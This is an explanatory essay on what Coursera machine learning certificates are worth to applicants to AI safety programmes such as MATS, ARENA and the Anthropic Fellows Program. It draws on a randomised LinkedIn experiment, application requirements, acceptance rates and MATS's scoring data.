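The best evidence on what a certificate is worth is a randomised experiment in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024). It covered about 880,000 people who had earned Coursera certificates in business, computer science, data science or information technology between September 2022 and March 2023. All of them came from developing countries or had no college degree. A random half got up to two notifications urging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a button that did it in two clicks. The first notification stressed how few people complete the course. The other half got no notifications and had to copy and paste a link to add the certificate.

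Everyone in the experiment had already taken a course and earned its certificate, so Athey and Palikot measured the value of displaying a certificate separately from the value of the teaching. Most of the certificates were for single courses, and fewer than 2% were for Specializations.

Athey and Palikot could follow the careers of about 37,000 people who had given Coursera their LinkedIn address. The notifications raised the share who displayed a certificate by 2.8 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the increase as 17 percentage points, but 17% is the relative increase.) Eight to twelve months later, 17.3% of the people without notifications had reported a new job, and the notifications raised that share by about one percentage point. For technology and management jobs, the notifications raised the share by 1.2 points, from 12.7%.

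The notifications helped people with the weakest job prospects most. Athey and Palikot trained a model to predict who would have found a job without the notifications, then split the sample into three groups by predicted chance. The notifications added 1.3 points in the lowest group, 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in the top group, and only the first estimate was clearly above zero. These estimates are too imprecise to show on their own that the groups differ, but another of Athey and Palikot's models found a clear difference.

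Athey and Palikot also estimated the effect of displaying a certificate, assuming that the whole gain in jobs went to the few people who shared one because of the notifications. Under that assumption, sharing raised the chance of a new technology or management job by 36 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 13 to 59. The estimate is too high if the notifications also prompted people to look for work. The notified group's profiles were no fuller than the other group's, which is some evidence against this, but people can apply for more jobs without editing their profiles.

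The result may not carry over to research jobs, for several reasons. The people who benefited had poor job prospects, while applicants to safety programmes tend to have strong ones (12 of the 26 people who finished ARENA's latest run had a PhD or were working on one). Athey and Palikot also counted a job as relevant if its title contained words such as "software", "data" or "manager", so they weren't looking for research posts. Most importantly, a certificate is most useful to a recruiter who has little other information about an applicant, and safety programmes set their own tests.

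Athey (2026) tested more demanding ways of showing skill in a trial of two programmes for women in Poland who wanted to move into technology. Both programmes had more applicants than places, so they admitted women at random. A year later, the programme that helped women build credible evidence of their skills had raised employment in technology by 11 percentage points, and the one that gave them mentors and a wider professional network had raised it by 15. These figures don't show that a portfolio beats a certificate, because a whole programme should have a larger effect than a pair of notifications. But safety selectors also look for evidence of skill and people who can vouch for it.

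### What safety programmes ask for

The table shows what three programmes have recently asked of applicants. The entries come from ARENA's call for its ninth run, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* and its winter 2027 application guide, and the January 2026 posting for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds people to do safety research for four months.

| Programme | Tests | References | Experience |
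|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Application form, coding test, online interview | Not among the listed steps | Good Python; some linear algebra, calculus and probability |
| MATS | Two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, then further stages | Contacts them for some applicants in the second stage | No earlier safety experience needed |
| Anthropic Fellows | Technical assessments, interviews, a research discussion | Checks them | Fluent Python; a strong technical background |

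The later stages of the MATS application vary by mentor. For summer 2026, MATS listed coding tests, work tests and interviews. In 2024, Nanda's stream relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

Anthropic, MATS and LASR Labs, a London research programme, don't require a machine learning certificate. Anthropic's posting lists research projects, work with language models, experience with deep learning libraries and open-source contributions as strengths, but not courses. A more recent Anthropic page says the company cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials", and that applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or earlier machine learning experience. In its autumn 2026 call, MATS welcomed technical researchers new to machine learning if they could show strong reasoning and research potential.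 LASR Labs set no specific experience requirements for summer 2026.

Admission is competitive despite these statements. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. ARENA's rate is similar, at about 6%. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. That page is one of several unsigned analyses hosted outside the programme's own website, so its figures are less reliable than an official report's, but they fit the trend.

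Certificates are also too common to set many applicants apart. Even if only 1% of the million people enrolled in the Deep Learning Specialization have finished it, about 10,000 people hold the certificate, many times the number of places.

### How MATS scored its applicants

The same analyses give an unusually detailed picture of selection. About 90% of applicants passed the first screen in summer 2026, so a certificate could have rescued few people there. The large cut came next, when MATS used language models to grade applicants' materials. For empirical research, it combined the grades like this:

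score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Machine learning engineering therefore made up 17.5% of the score. If MATS marked everything out of 10, and months of courses raised someone's machine learning mark from 4 to 7, their total would rise by about 0.5. The same three-point improvement in research skills would add 1.5, or 0.9 if the research was only distantly related to the mentors' work, because MATS reduced the mark for less relevant experience.

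MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* comes closest to testing whether courses work as a signal. Applicants ticked the kinds of AI safety involvement they had, such as a structured course or a research programme. The analysis compares the number of kinds ticked with whether any mentor ranked the applicant for a place. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher count than a randomly chosen unranked one about 52.5% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% for guessing.

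This count lumps together a weekend course and a year of research, and it covers only safety courses, so it can't show what Ng's certificates are worth. It does suggest that collecting entries for a CV is a poor strategy. A question that asked applicants to rank AI risks by importance did better, at about 65%. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on that question, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. An introductory machine learning course doesn't teach people to answer that question.

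References seem to matter more than certificates. The overview, MATS (2026), reports that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than other references. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post, safety organisations have few senior people with time to supervise, so they look for newcomers who need little help, and the most convincing evidence of this comes from a trusted colleague who has worked with the applicant. A small project with a collaborator can provide that evidence, but an online course can't, because nobody at Coursera has watched the learner work.

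Selectors may not be measuring the right things either. In three earlier MATS cohorts, scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. This is partly to be expected, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and most of them had high scores that left little to distinguish them. But other information from applications did only somewhat better, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, each with fewer than 60 people, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor.

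With so much noise in selection, a rejection says fairly little about whether someone could do the work.

### Two older hiring tests

Some employers have described the skill they look for by naming a task a candidate should be able to do. 80,000 Hours quotes two examples in its 2023 career review, both now at least three years old. At Google DeepMind, a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours would probably have got an interview if they shared the safety team's interests. A hiring manager at Anthropic would have interviewed someone straight away if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex new feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

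Where a person learned the skills doesn't matter for either test, and both require far more than Ng's courses teach. The Anthropic task, for instance, involves navigating a very large codebase and changing it without breaking anything.

AI assistants have made both tests less informative. An agent can now do much of the work of a replication or a bug fix, so the finished product is weaker evidence of the applicant's ability. It now matters more whether applicants can explain the choices behind the work, which a research discussion can reveal. Selectors are also wary of AI use in the application itself. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of it with a language model unless a particular test or form allows it, monitors for this and may disqualify offenders. Coursera's graded notebooks have no comparable check, which gives selectors another reason to discount the certificate.

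### What the knowledge is worth without the certificate

A course can still help someone who never mentions it, because selectors test some of what it teaches. Ng's courses are good preparation for interview questions about why a model does well on its training data but badly on new examples, or what to try when the loss stops falling. The quizzes on error analysis are some preparation for a work test with messy results. The courses help less with a research discussion, because the applicant needs to have done some research to discuss.

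MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* identifies the test behind those three cohorts' scores as a standard industry coding assessment. That kind of test rewards people who can write and extend working programs quickly without help. Filling gaps in course notebooks is poor practice for it, so an applicant with a few weeks left would do better to write small Python programs under a time limit than to start another course.

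The course can also lead to a published project, which selectors value more than the certificate. Someone who learned logistic regression from Ng might train a probe on GPT-2, compare it with one trained on shuffled labels, and publish the code with a page on what went wrong. A selector can read that in ten minutes and ask about it, whereas the certificate only shows that the person passed the exercises.

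A certificate is most useful as a signal outside the safety field. 80,000 Hours thinks the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, and suggests that future safety researchers also consider ordinary software jobs. Athey and Palikot's results apply almost directly to someone without a degree who is applying for a first technical post, and adding the certificate to a LinkedIn profile takes a minute. In a later safety application, the job would count for more than the certificate that helped get it. Degrees still matter for some posts. Under its standard terms for full-time staff, which don't apply to its fellows, Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, and 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD.

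At least one fellowship at an AI company includes courses in its application. Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows* describes a programme that places people in mission-driven organisations to help those organisations use AI. Applicants take two Anthropic courses, one on AI fluency and one on its model Claude. The programme involves no safety research. Anthropic chose the courses itself and still follows them with a take-home assessment and interviews.
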